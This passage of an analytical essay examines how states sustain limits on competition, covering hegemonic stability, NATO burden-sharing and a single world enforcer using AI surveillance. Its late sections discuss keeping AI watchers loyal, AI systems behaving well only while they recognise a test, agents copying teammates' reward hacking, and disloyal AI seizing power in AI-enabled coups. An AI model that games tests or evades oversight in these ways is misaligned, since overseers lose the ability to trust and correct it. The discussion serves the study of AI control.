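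Even during rapid change, a state can give up a limit at any time because it expects to fall behind. But a leader who expects to spend ten years in office would see his country's share fall by only about two percentage points in that time, which is a weak reason to abolish a popular limit unless he also fears an invasion.

### Limits that make a state stronger

Many limits raise output. The ban on dumping leaves the lake's producers with 960 a year after inspection costs, instead of 600, so they could outgrow the producers on a lake of the same size without the ban. Similarly, in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, the group with sanctions drew members away from its rival. Bostrom's argument is consistent with this because it exempts the most productive policy. But it implies pressure on any stricter limit, such as one that stopped the ten old plants from dumping, which would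 cost more than it saved.

Even a limit that raises total output is at risk if much of the benefit crosses a border. Suppose the border between two states runs through the middle of the lake, with fifty producers on each side, and each state would need to spend 20 on inspections. Their incomes are then:

| | Both enforce the limit | Only the other state enforces it | Only this state enforces it | Neither enforces it |
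|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state's income | 480 | 502 | 278 | 300 |

Each state gains 22 by abandoning the limit, whatever the other does, but if both abandon it, each loses 180. The states face the same problem the producers originally faced, and they have no inspectorate above them.

Competition between states therefore threatens some limits much more than others. A limit that raises output at home is fairly safe. Limits are more vulnerable when they mostly benefit foreigners or protect something that doesn't count as output, like a free Sunday.

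### War and the survival of states

Falling behind economically is more dangerous if stronger states conquer weaker ones. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, a ruler who wanted to win wars needed soldiers and money, so he built up a tax administration and disarmed the lords who might challenge him at home. Rulers who didn't do this tended to lose their territory to those who did. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues later found that European states that gained land through war between 1490 and 1790 tended to keep growing.

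Tilly's history supports Bostrom's claim that selection acts between powers. But this selection often favoured the states that most enforced limits on competition at home. A ban on private armies, for example, limits competition among nobles, and a king who could impose one was also more dangerous to his neighbours.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so roughly 0.5 per cent of them died each year. After 1945 outright conquest became very rare, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as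 violent state deaths, although they left the borders in place. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

Even before 1945, state deaths are weak evidence that limiting competition at home was fatal, since states may have died because of their location rather than their laws. Fazal argues in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that the most vulnerable states were buffers, which lie between two rivals. For example, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland in the late eighteenth century.

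Fazal attributes the decline of conquest largely to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States promoted after 1945. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more afraid of war and that trade gave countries a cheaper way to get one another's resources. The norm limits competition between states, and states have enforced it, as when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after the 1990 invasion.

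Secure borders protect bad rulers as well as good limits. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that leaders of weak states no longer had to concentrate on defending their borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could focus on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. In Tilly's Europe, one of those neighbours might well have replaced him.

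Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has tested the norm more severely than any other war since 1945. Russia held 27 per cent of the country within a month, but only 19 to 20 per cent in November 2026, according to *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that uses data from American research institutes. The front hardly moved during 2026. In *Uncertain Precedents for Redrawing Russian–Ukrainian Border in Post-Soviet Space*, Goble (2026) writes that Russia is not close to its goal of absorbing all of Ukraine, but that some proposed compromises would move the border. On 4 December, Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that European, Ukrainian and American officials were preparing for peace talks with Russia.

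Foreign weapons and sanctions on Russia have helped Ukraine survive, but it has also had to devote a huge share of its output to the war. A country in that position can keep few limits on competition that reduce output.

Smaller conquests may damage the norm against conquest more because they provoke less resistance. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, gives the example of Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew little response from other countries. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, warn that President Trump's threats to take territory by force are also eroding the norm. Events up to 2026 still fit Fazal's account better than Tilly's, since states lose pieces of land but seldom disappear. But Fazal had warned in *State Death* that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

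### Strong defences and useful allies

A weak state can also survive because attacking it would do the attacker too much harm. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would. In the growth example, the restrained power takes about three centuries to fall that far behind economically. Distance can also protect a weak society. Some people in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, still live by hunting and gathering, probably because farmers could not reach them until ships improved.

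A defence like this protects what a state already has, but it doesn't secure a share of unclaimed resources. Bostrom worries that a restrained power could lose out on these resources even if it survives.

Bostrom also doubts that the less productive side would necessarily die out in an all-out war. Some of its members might join the coalition that ends up winning and demand protection in return. He thinks this could keep them safe permanently if future technology let allies make permanent commitments that others could verify. Without such technology, the stronger partners could abandon them after the victory.

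### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has shaped and that almost no one would have chosen. Any one of his three conditions (a world government, strong coordination among states without a common ruler, or a strong defensive advantage) might prevent it, but none is guaranteed to. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi notes that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

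Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States have also jointly limited the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements between hostile states are harder to sustain. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of a war. But the state with the larger share would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

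Jon Hovi and colleagues suggest that countries should deposit money when they join an environmental treaty and lose it if they break the treaty. On the divided lake, a state gains 22 a year by abandoning the limit, so to be deterred it would have to lose more than that for each year it dumps. Both states would also have to trust someone to hold the money and decide when to keep it.

Assadi also considers machines that rivals would build together to enforce a treaty. In a 2015 programming contest that illustrated the danger, entrants wrote software for a fictional disarmament inspection. The winning program looked legitimate but could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

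Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who sets these probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.21. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out or lose control to AI systems first, the figure falls to 0.19. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, but doesn't argue for any particular estimate. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of a world government, and gives each of the other conditions a 50 per cent chance, gets 0.025.

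The product is the probability that none of the three conditions will hold. It is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future only if humanity needs at least one of the conditions to avoid that future. If so, the true probability may be higher, because competition could still lead to such a future even if one of the conditions held.

Assadi states this assumption openly, but some of the objections to Bostrom's argument also count against it. The limits that people care about might raise productivity, or technology might never stay stable long enough for selection to work. If there were a 40 per cent chance that some factor like these would prevent an evolutionary future in a world with none of the three conditions, the lower bound would fall from 0.21 to 0.13.

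## What enforcement costs a dominant power

States can maintain limits on competition without a world government if one of them is strong enough to do most of the enforcing. International relations scholars call such a state a hegemon, and their usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. The limits include rules against seizing territory, closing sea lanes and raising tariffs. A large country can sometimes gain by taxing imports, but if every country does so, they all trade less and most end up poorer.

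Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes the "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. Writers who use the theory often combine three claims:

- order among states needs a dominant power;
- the dominant power gains by supplying order;
- supplying it weakens the dominant power.

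If all three claims are true, the arrangement destroys itself. The enforcer falls behind the states it protects until it can no longer enforce anything, and no one else will take over. Each claim can be true without the others.

### When one member pays for everyone

The lake shows why a powerful member might pay for a limit that benefits everybody. Inspections cost 40 a year and the limit is worth 400. Suppose one family buys thirty of the hundred plants. The limit is worth 120 to the family, so it would rather pay the whole 40 than go without. A member gains by paying alone when

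its share of the benefit × 400 > 40

This requires a share of more than a tenth, the same threshold that a settled bandit faces. Each of a hundred equal producers has a share of only one hundredth.

A dominant power can profit from enforcing a limit that it breaks itself. Like a protective agency, the family would want its own plants to stop dumping only if it had at least 51 of them. With thirty, it could pay for 28 visits a year to the other seventy and let its own dump. That would leave it with about 322 a year, compared with 272 if it treated its own waste too. With the family dumping, the other seventy producers would earn about 7.6 each, less than the 10 they would earn on a clean lake but more than the 6 they would earn with no limit.

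Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained why smaller members of an alliance pay less than their share. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy. Forces that deter the enemy protect both, whoever pays for them. Suppose a unit of defence costs 10, and the nth unit is worth 40 − 2n to Big and half as much, 20 − n, to Little. Alone, Big would buy 15 units and Little would buy 10. When they are allied, Big still buys 15. Little gets a third of the benefit but buys none, because a sixteenth unit would cost 10 and be worth only 4 to it.

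The alliance also has too little defence. The sixteenth unit is worth 12 to the two allies together and costs 10, but neither will buy it alone.

In practice small allies do spend something on defence, partly because free protection leaves them with more money to spend and partly because they want forces for their own purposes. In 1964 Portugal spent 7.7 per cent of its national income on defence, the second-highest share in NATO, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces than a friendly one, though it will coordinate them less well.

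"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) tested its theory that larger members bear a disproportionate share of an alliance's costs on the fourteen NATO members for which it had 1964 figures. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 per cent, and the paper's figures imply an average of 5.6 per cent for the other thirteen combined. The United States had 60 per cent of the alliance's income and paid for 71 per cent of its military spending, but some of that money paid for forces in Asia that had little to do with defending Europe.

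### The 1930s and the need for a leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the standard case that a stable world economy needs a country that keeps its market open to goods nobody else will buy, continues lending abroad in bad times, and lends to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but was no longer able to after 1929, and the United States was able but unwilling. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, other countries retaliated, and by early 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two-thirds.

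The slump and falling prices would have reduced trade in any case, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of having no leader. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) argued that free trade needs a leading power, and compared six periods from 1820 onwards. By his own account, the theory explained only three of them well. Britain kept its market open long after it had lost its lead, and the United States was slow to open its market after taking the lead.

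Even in the periods that best fit hegemonic stability theory, the dominant power had help. When Barings, a London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from France and Russia. This happened under the gold standard, and *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how specialists credit that system's stability to Britain's dominance.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon pays for something everyone enjoys, from a coercive one, in which it makes others contribute. He argues that both assume the other states cannot act together. If they can, a few mid-sized powers may replace a hegemon. Suppose four families own eight plants each on the lake. The limit is worth 32 to each family, so none will pay its cost of 40 alone, but any two can split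 the cost and gain 12 each. Each family would prefer that the others pay, but four families can reach a bargain more easily than a hundred producers. Snidal adds that a hegemon's decline may even help, because states that used to leave the work to it can see that order now depends on them.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that existing institutions can also keep order after the state that set them up has weakened, because rules are easier to maintain than to create. Governments can learn from treaties and international organisations who is complying, and a government that cheats finds it harder to make its next agreement. Similarly, in El Mouden and her colleagues' model of animal groups, policing persists more easily than it starts.

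The World Trade Organization's recent history partly supports Keohane. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court until the court stopped working in December 2019. The next year, the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute, but it binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined.

### Whether leading wears out the leader

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that a dominant power expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. After that, the cost of holding its position tends to rise faster than its income. Rivals copy its weapons, so it needs more force to get the same result. Its allies let it pay, and its citizens get used to comfort and resist higher taxes. Its technology and methods spread abroad, and other economies catch up.

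Paul Kennedy used the term "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) to mean that a state has more commitments than it can afford to defend at once. He suggested that spending more than 10 per cent of national income on arms for a long time is likely to slow growth, and that 5 per cent may be enough to do so in a weak economy.

The spread of technology can reduce a dominant power's lead much more than military costs do. If a power that would otherwise grow at 3 per cent a year spends 3 per cent of its output on enforcing rules for others, and all of that money would have gone into investments earning 10 per cent, its growth falls to 2.7 per cent. After fifty years its economy is about 14 per cent smaller than it would have been. But a rival that grows at 5 per cent by copying the leader's methods would multiply its size relative to the leader by 2.6 over the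 same period, even if the leader spent nothing on enforcement.

Assuming that all the money for enforcement comes out of investment is harsh but not absurd. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that defence spending and investment together seemed to be a remarkably constant share of national income. Enforcement can also help rivals catch up, because secure borders and sea lanes let them spend less on arms and trade more. Japan spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence during much of its rapid growth after the Second World War.

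Economic historians estimate that Britain spent an average of around 3 per cent of its national income on its military between 1870 and 1913, a smaller share than France or Russia. In 1889 it committed itself to a fleet as strong as the next two largest navies combined. Its annual naval spending rose from about £15 million that year to almost £50 million in 1913, or from roughly 1 to 2 per cent of national income. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback argued that the empire was a poor bargain for British taxpayers, partly because colonies such as Canada and Australia contributed little to their own defence.

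A burden of this size can explain only a small part of Britain's relative decline. The United States, which overtook Britain, spent less than 1 per cent, leaving a gap of two or three percentage points. The growth example assumes a gap of about that size and produces a loss of only 14 per cent over half a century.

The American figures fit Gilpin's account even less well. If the cost of dominance rose faster than income, military spending should have taken a growing share of GDP. That share was about 5 per cent in 1950, 14 per cent in 1953 during the Korean War, 9 per cent in the mid-1960s, 6 per cent in the mid-1980s and 3 per cent around 2000. It rose to nearly 5 per cent during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but had fallen to 3.19 per cent in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Soviet Union fits Kennedy's warning much better. American intelligence estimated that it spent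 about 15 per cent of its output on its military in the 1980s, shortly before it broke up. Its collapse also made dominance cheaper for the United States, at least for a while.

### What a dominant power gets back

The third claim also leaves out what the hegemon gains from its position. Foreign governments and banks hold dollars as reserves, so the United States can borrow more cheaply than it otherwise could, an advantage the French finance minister Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained of in the 1960s as an "exorbitant privilege". Carla Norrlof, in *America's Global Advantage* (2010), argues that such advantages in finance, trade and security reinforce one another and that the United States gains more from leading than it loses.

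The financial gain alone seems too small to support that conclusion. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2009 that the dollar's role was worth a net 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP a year to the United States, about a tenth of what the country was then spending on its military. Daniel Drezner, in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay* (2013), doubts that military strength brings in much of the other income either. Investors may want dollars because American markets are large and open, in which case a smaller navy wouldn't drive them away.

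A hegemon can also make others pay for enforcement. After the American-led coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, allies such as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the war cost the United States. This is closer to Snidal's coercive version of hegemony than to the benevolent one, although most of the contributors had their own reasons to protect the oil supply.

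### Whose defence the money buys

Most military budgets don't separate the cost of protecting a country from the cost of upholding rules for others. A destroyer that escorts foreign tankers can also defend California. Bringing soldiers home from Germany saves little unless the army then disbands their units.

NATO's common fund, which pays for shared operations, equipment and headquarters, is the spending that most clearly serves the whole alliance. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, puts the fund at about $5.2 billion in 2025. The American share is 14.9 per cent, or about $0.8 billion, which is less than a thousandth of total American military spending of $838 billion.

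A rough upper limit on the cost is the difference between what the United States spends on defence and what it would spend to protect only its own territory. NATO's European members and Canada together spent 1.4 per cent of their GDP on defence in 2014 (NATO, 2026). If the United States could manage with the same share, the rest of its spending would be about 1.8 per cent of GDP. The allies could spend so little partly because the United States protected them, but the United States is easier to defend, with oceans on two sides and no strong neighbour. Some of the 1.8 per cent pays for aims that nobody else shares, so the cost of upholding rules for others is probably well below that figure.

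Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is easier to separate from national defence. It wasn't strictly a limit on competition, because it protected enslaved people rather than Britain's rivals, but Britain had to enforce it against other states' ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 people died in it. Warships accounted for only a small part of the cost. Most of it came from lost trade and damage to Britain's sugar colonies, whose competitors kept importing slaves. A military budget can therefore also understate what enforcement costs a hegemon.

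### NATO since the Hague pledge

At a summit in The Hague in 2025, NATO members promised to raise core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035 and to spend up to another 1.5 per cent on related needs such as protecting infrastructure. Estimates in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research centre, show how far the burden has shifted since Olson and Zeckhauser wrote:

| | 1964 | 2026 |
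|---|---|---|
| US share of NATO military spending | 71% | 57% |
| US military spending, share of national income | 9.0% | just over 3% |
| Other members' military spending, share of national income | 5.6% | 2.5% |

The United States has about 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP, based on the figures in The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. It still pays more than its share, but the excess is about half what it was.

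The size of a member's economy no longer reliably predicts the share of GDP it spends on defence. Lithuania spends the most, at 5.33 per cent, followed by Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92, Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65. The first four border Russia or its ally Belarus. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one does, and argued that allies stop leaving the work to others in times of great danger. But a theory that predicts large members will spend more, except where small ones feel threatened, cannot be tested without an independent measure of the threat.

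American pressure and Russian aggression have both pushed allied defence spending up, and their effects are hard to separate. NATO's European members and Canada raised their spending by 54 per cent in real terms between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS, and much of that rise came before the Hague pledge. Their share of the alliance's total grew from 30.3 per cent in 2021 to 40.7 per cent in 2025, and ICDS expects it to reach 42.7 per cent in 2026.

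### A hegemon that wants payment

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) announces a change of policy. It declares an end to "propping up the entire world order like Atlas", says allies have shifted the cost of their defence onto Americans, and says wealthy allies must take primary responsibility for their own regions. Its diagnosis is much like Kennedy's, since it blames earlier governments for overestimating what the country could afford.

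Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could get more from small ones by threatening to abandon them. If the United States had abandoned Europe in 1966, it would have strengthened its own enemy, so its allies had little reason to believe that it would. The threat is more believable from a government that ranks Europe below the Western Hemisphere. In June 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a review of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe. Allies feared a cut of 25,000, but by November the expected cut was about 5,000 because Washington approved of their higher spending, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026).

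The review was still unfinished at the start of December. *European Hunger Games* (Cook, 2026) describes European governments trying to convince Washington that they most deserve to host American troops. This rivalry suggests that American protection isn't entirely a public good. A brigade in Poland protects Poland more than it protects Portugal, so the United States can reward allies who pay and withdraw from those who don't. The United States has saved little money so far. ICDS expects American military spending to reach $850 billion in 2026, slightly more than in 2025.

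The strategy still lists freedom of navigation among America's core interests, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz tested that commitment in 2026. Iran largely closed the strait, a narrow route for much of the world's oil, after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. In July President Trump called the United States the guardian of the strait and announced a 20 per cent fee on ships to cover the cost of protecting them, although Washington had earlier condemned Iran for planning to charge ships. Gulf News' *Trump backtracks on planned 20% toll on Hormuz ships* (2026) reports that he dropped the fee a day later in exchange for promises of investment from Gulf states.

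The United States therefore kept enforcing but wanted payment, and its enforcement was only partly successful. In mid-November, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre, reported about 34 American-assisted passages a day, with traffic still below its 2025 level. Attacks were more frequent in October and November than in any earlier month of the war, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026).

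Hormuz is an example of an enforcer that exempts itself from its own rule. The US Navy helped merchant ships through the strait while blockading Iranian ports, and by 11 November it had turned back nearly 150 commercial vessels and disabled five. Hormuz is a poor test of what happens when a hegemon stops enforcing, because the closure followed an American attack and the United States never withdrew.

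## A single worldwide enforcer and automated policing

A hegemon spends resources upholding limits while its rivals grow. An enforcer with no rivals would avoid that problem. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because they could become rivals.

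### What a singleton removes and what it leaves

The restrained power in the growth example lost ground only because it had a faster-growing rival. Without the rival, slow growth would reduce its income somewhat but not endanger it. Bostrom argues that a singleton, which has no rivals, could therefore protect unproductive practices without putting its survival at risk.

A singleton has no outside rival to displace it, but it can still be captured, drift or face challenges from within. Bostrom says that to be sure of lasting, it must prevent any internal group from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution. It might tax the fastest-growing kinds of mind more heavily, or ban the most dangerous kinds. Selection can also continue among its own officials. If it promotes those who report the fewest breaches, officials who hide breaches will rise.

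Rival states also help to correct failures. When a state is badly run, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and richer neighbours give reformers a model to copy. Bostrom points out that none of this would help people under a bad singleton. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might forbid the experiments that could reveal a better way. He adds that such a government may be more prone than a state to drift, because it is further from the people it governs. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go.

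Suppose ten lakes each have their own inspectorate, and each inspectorate has a 2 per cent chance of capture every year. Captured inspectorates recover after ten years on average, because producers can see that other lakes are cleaner. In the long run, about one lake in six is badly policed at any given time. Now suppose a single inspectorate polices all ten lakes and never recovers from capture, because nobody has anything to compare it with. Even if its yearly chance of capture is only 0.1 per cent, it has a 63 per cent chance of capture within a thousand years, and once it is captured, all ten lakes stay dirty. Keeping that risk below 5 per cent requires a yearly chance of capture no higher than about 1 in 20,000.

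### The price of watching everyone

Most limits on competition don't require constant surveillance of everyone. A fine can deter a producer who dumps waste in a lake for money, and the lake can survive a few breaches. Bostrom makes a similar point about a hypothetical world with much worse global warming. Because emissions take time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

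He proposes universal surveillance for a different problem, in which one person could destroy a city using materials that anyone can get. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people today. Since no penalty would deter them, the enforcer would have to stop them before they act.

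Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. If this costs about $140 per person a year, he writes, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. SIPRI's figures for 2025 imply a population of about 8.2 billion and an output of about $115 trillion, so the system would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, still roughly 1 per cent of output. That is two-fifths of world military spending, and a singleton might need much smaller armed forces. Bostrom thinks the system could also save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

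But the $140 is an assumption, and whether it is realistic depends partly on false alarms. Suppose an officer costs $7 an hour, roughly average world output per person divided by a 2,000-hour working year, and spends six minutes on each alert. If the software wrongly flags each person once a week, the officers cost about $36 per person a year. If it wrongly flags each person once a day, they cost about $255, far more than the whole budget.

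False alarms also harm innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose a system catches nearly all of the world's 8,200 plotters and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It then imprisons 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. To imprison only a hundred per plotter, it would have to wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

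### One AI for every person

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stay in power for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They conclude that the institution probably could, but they make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such an institution. It could survive a strike or a mutiny by its human subjects because AI systems would do all the work it depended on. Its opponents would have to take active steps to overthrow it, and it could assign a loyal AI to watch each of them.

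In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Running them all year would cost $87,600. Doing this for 8.2 billion people would cost more than six times the world's annual output, so the proposal depends on much cheaper computing. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. To reach Bostrom's $140 a year, the price would have to fall from $10 an hour to 1.6 cents, a factor of about 630. That would take about 11 years at the fastest rate and 36 at the slowest.

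A more general version of their argument doesn't depend on reaching a particular price. They expect AI systems to far outnumber people eventually. If there were a hundred for every person, assigning one to watch each person would take only 1 per cent of them. In 2022 there were enough chips to run at most a few million systems of this size, so even one system per person would take more than a thousand times as many chips.

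Finnveden and colleagues also think that the institution may not need to watch everyone. To stay in power, it might only need to control weapons that could defeat it and stop people from escaping beyond its reach, where they could build up a rival. This might be cheap, as nuclear inspections are, if dangerous weapons and spacecraft are hard to build in secret. It would be expensive if people could make bombs from glass and batteries. They are least sure about computer attacks, because hackers might do more damage in a world with such centralised power. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could prevent escape by delaying space settlement until it could ensure that settlers and their descendants would want to obey its basic laws.

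Controlling weapons keeps an enforcer in power, but it doesn't enforce other limits. A world authority that had confiscated every gun on the lake would still need to make 40 visits a year to stop the dumping. The cost of staying in power is therefore only part of what a world authority would spend on enforcement.

### Keeping the watchers loyal

All of this assumes that the AI watchers stay loyal, which Finnveden and colleagues consider less certain than the rest of their argument. They expect that people could eventually build systems that reliably pursue an institution's goals, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing AI and take as long as it needed to examine its own. Errors in stored data are a minor problem, because computers can keep many copies and correct any that differ. But an AI system has to learn about the world to do its job, and it might drift from its task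 if its goals change as it learns.

One remedy is to reset systems often to a state that the institution has already tested. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it only the information it needs, and ask for a judgement. Resetting also removes some of the usual routes to capture, because an inspector whose memory is erased every evening can't become friends with a producer or look forward to a job at the producer's plant.

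Some tasks take too long for frequent resets. For these, Finnveden and colleagues propose having systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more and block any catastrophic action. This again raises the problem of who supervises the supervisors, but the chain of supervision can end with a copy that has just been reset.

They also suggest redundancy, in which several systems judge the same case separately and the majority decides. If each system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03 per cent. But if the same misleading argument fools every copy in 5 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong at least that often, no matter how many copies vote. Giving the copies different backgrounds and presenting the evidence in different orders would expose some of these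 shared errors.

The institution could also test its systems in simulations, including simulated crises in which disloyalty would matter most. But a disloyal system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue that revealed the test. The testers could also inspect the system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

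Evidence from late 2026 suggests that testing and redundancy are harder than this. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that one model considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of cases. How much this matters depends on how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it almost always does, its good behaviour in tests may well carry over, but if it seldom does, the tests are a poor guide to its behaviour there.

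Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that AI agents copy their teammates' cheating. If systems can see one another's work, their errors are not independent, so a majority vote gives less protection. Keeping the voters apart would help, but supervisors have to see the behaviour they are checking. Both findings are about current models, while Finnveden and colleagues describe what an institution with plenty of time could eventually build. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against trusting automated supervisors soon than against ever being able to trust them.

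If an institution still feared drift, it could keep its AI systems away from unfamiliar arguments, forbid some kinds of philosophy, or even stop all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because it could do so by stagnating completely. Unlike a state with rivals, a singleton could do this without being overtaken. Stagnation would cost far more than any surveillance system. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, fifty years of stagnation would leave output at 37 per cent of what it would have been.

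### Enforcers that cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, commandos of the KGB, the Soviet security service, refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that automation could remove this check, because a small group that controlled AI forces would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

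Suppose a ruler needs twenty army units to attack a crowd, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is only 36 per cent. But twenty machines running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse, so with the same 5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that all twenty obey would be about 95 per cent.

This uniformity could also protect people, if the software's designers made it refuse to take part in a coup. Nobody could then win over the machines one by one with threats or bribes. But a ruler who already controls the software can change its definition of a coup.

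Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system to operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose there are five, each with a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 95 per cent chance of approving a legitimate request. If all five must agree, only about one attempted abuse in 3,000 succeeds, but almost a quarter of legitimate requests fail. If any three approvals are enough, nearly all legitimate requests succeed, but so do 6 per cent of attempted abuses. Requiring unanimity would be dangerous in an emergency that left only hours to act.

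A ruler who replaces people with AI may also lose control of the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who seized power this way would make it very easy for disloyal systems to take power, because he could not easily use people to control them and would have to trust them.

### A power that is hard to take back

Even if the first people to run a worldwide surveillance system are honest, their successors may abuse it. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency, since it would take years to build and a new threat might allow only days. He concedes that this would create a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in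 calm times could pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He adds that protection from mass destruction might be worth some extra risk of tyranny.

The risk that a worldwide enforcer becomes tyrannical could be as serious as the risk it is meant to remove. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as the devastation of civilisation. The Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's people in the 1970s, so a world government that killed the same share would exceed his threshold. A milder tyranny might still suppress inventions that could strengthen its opponents, including some that would protect people from dangerous technologies.

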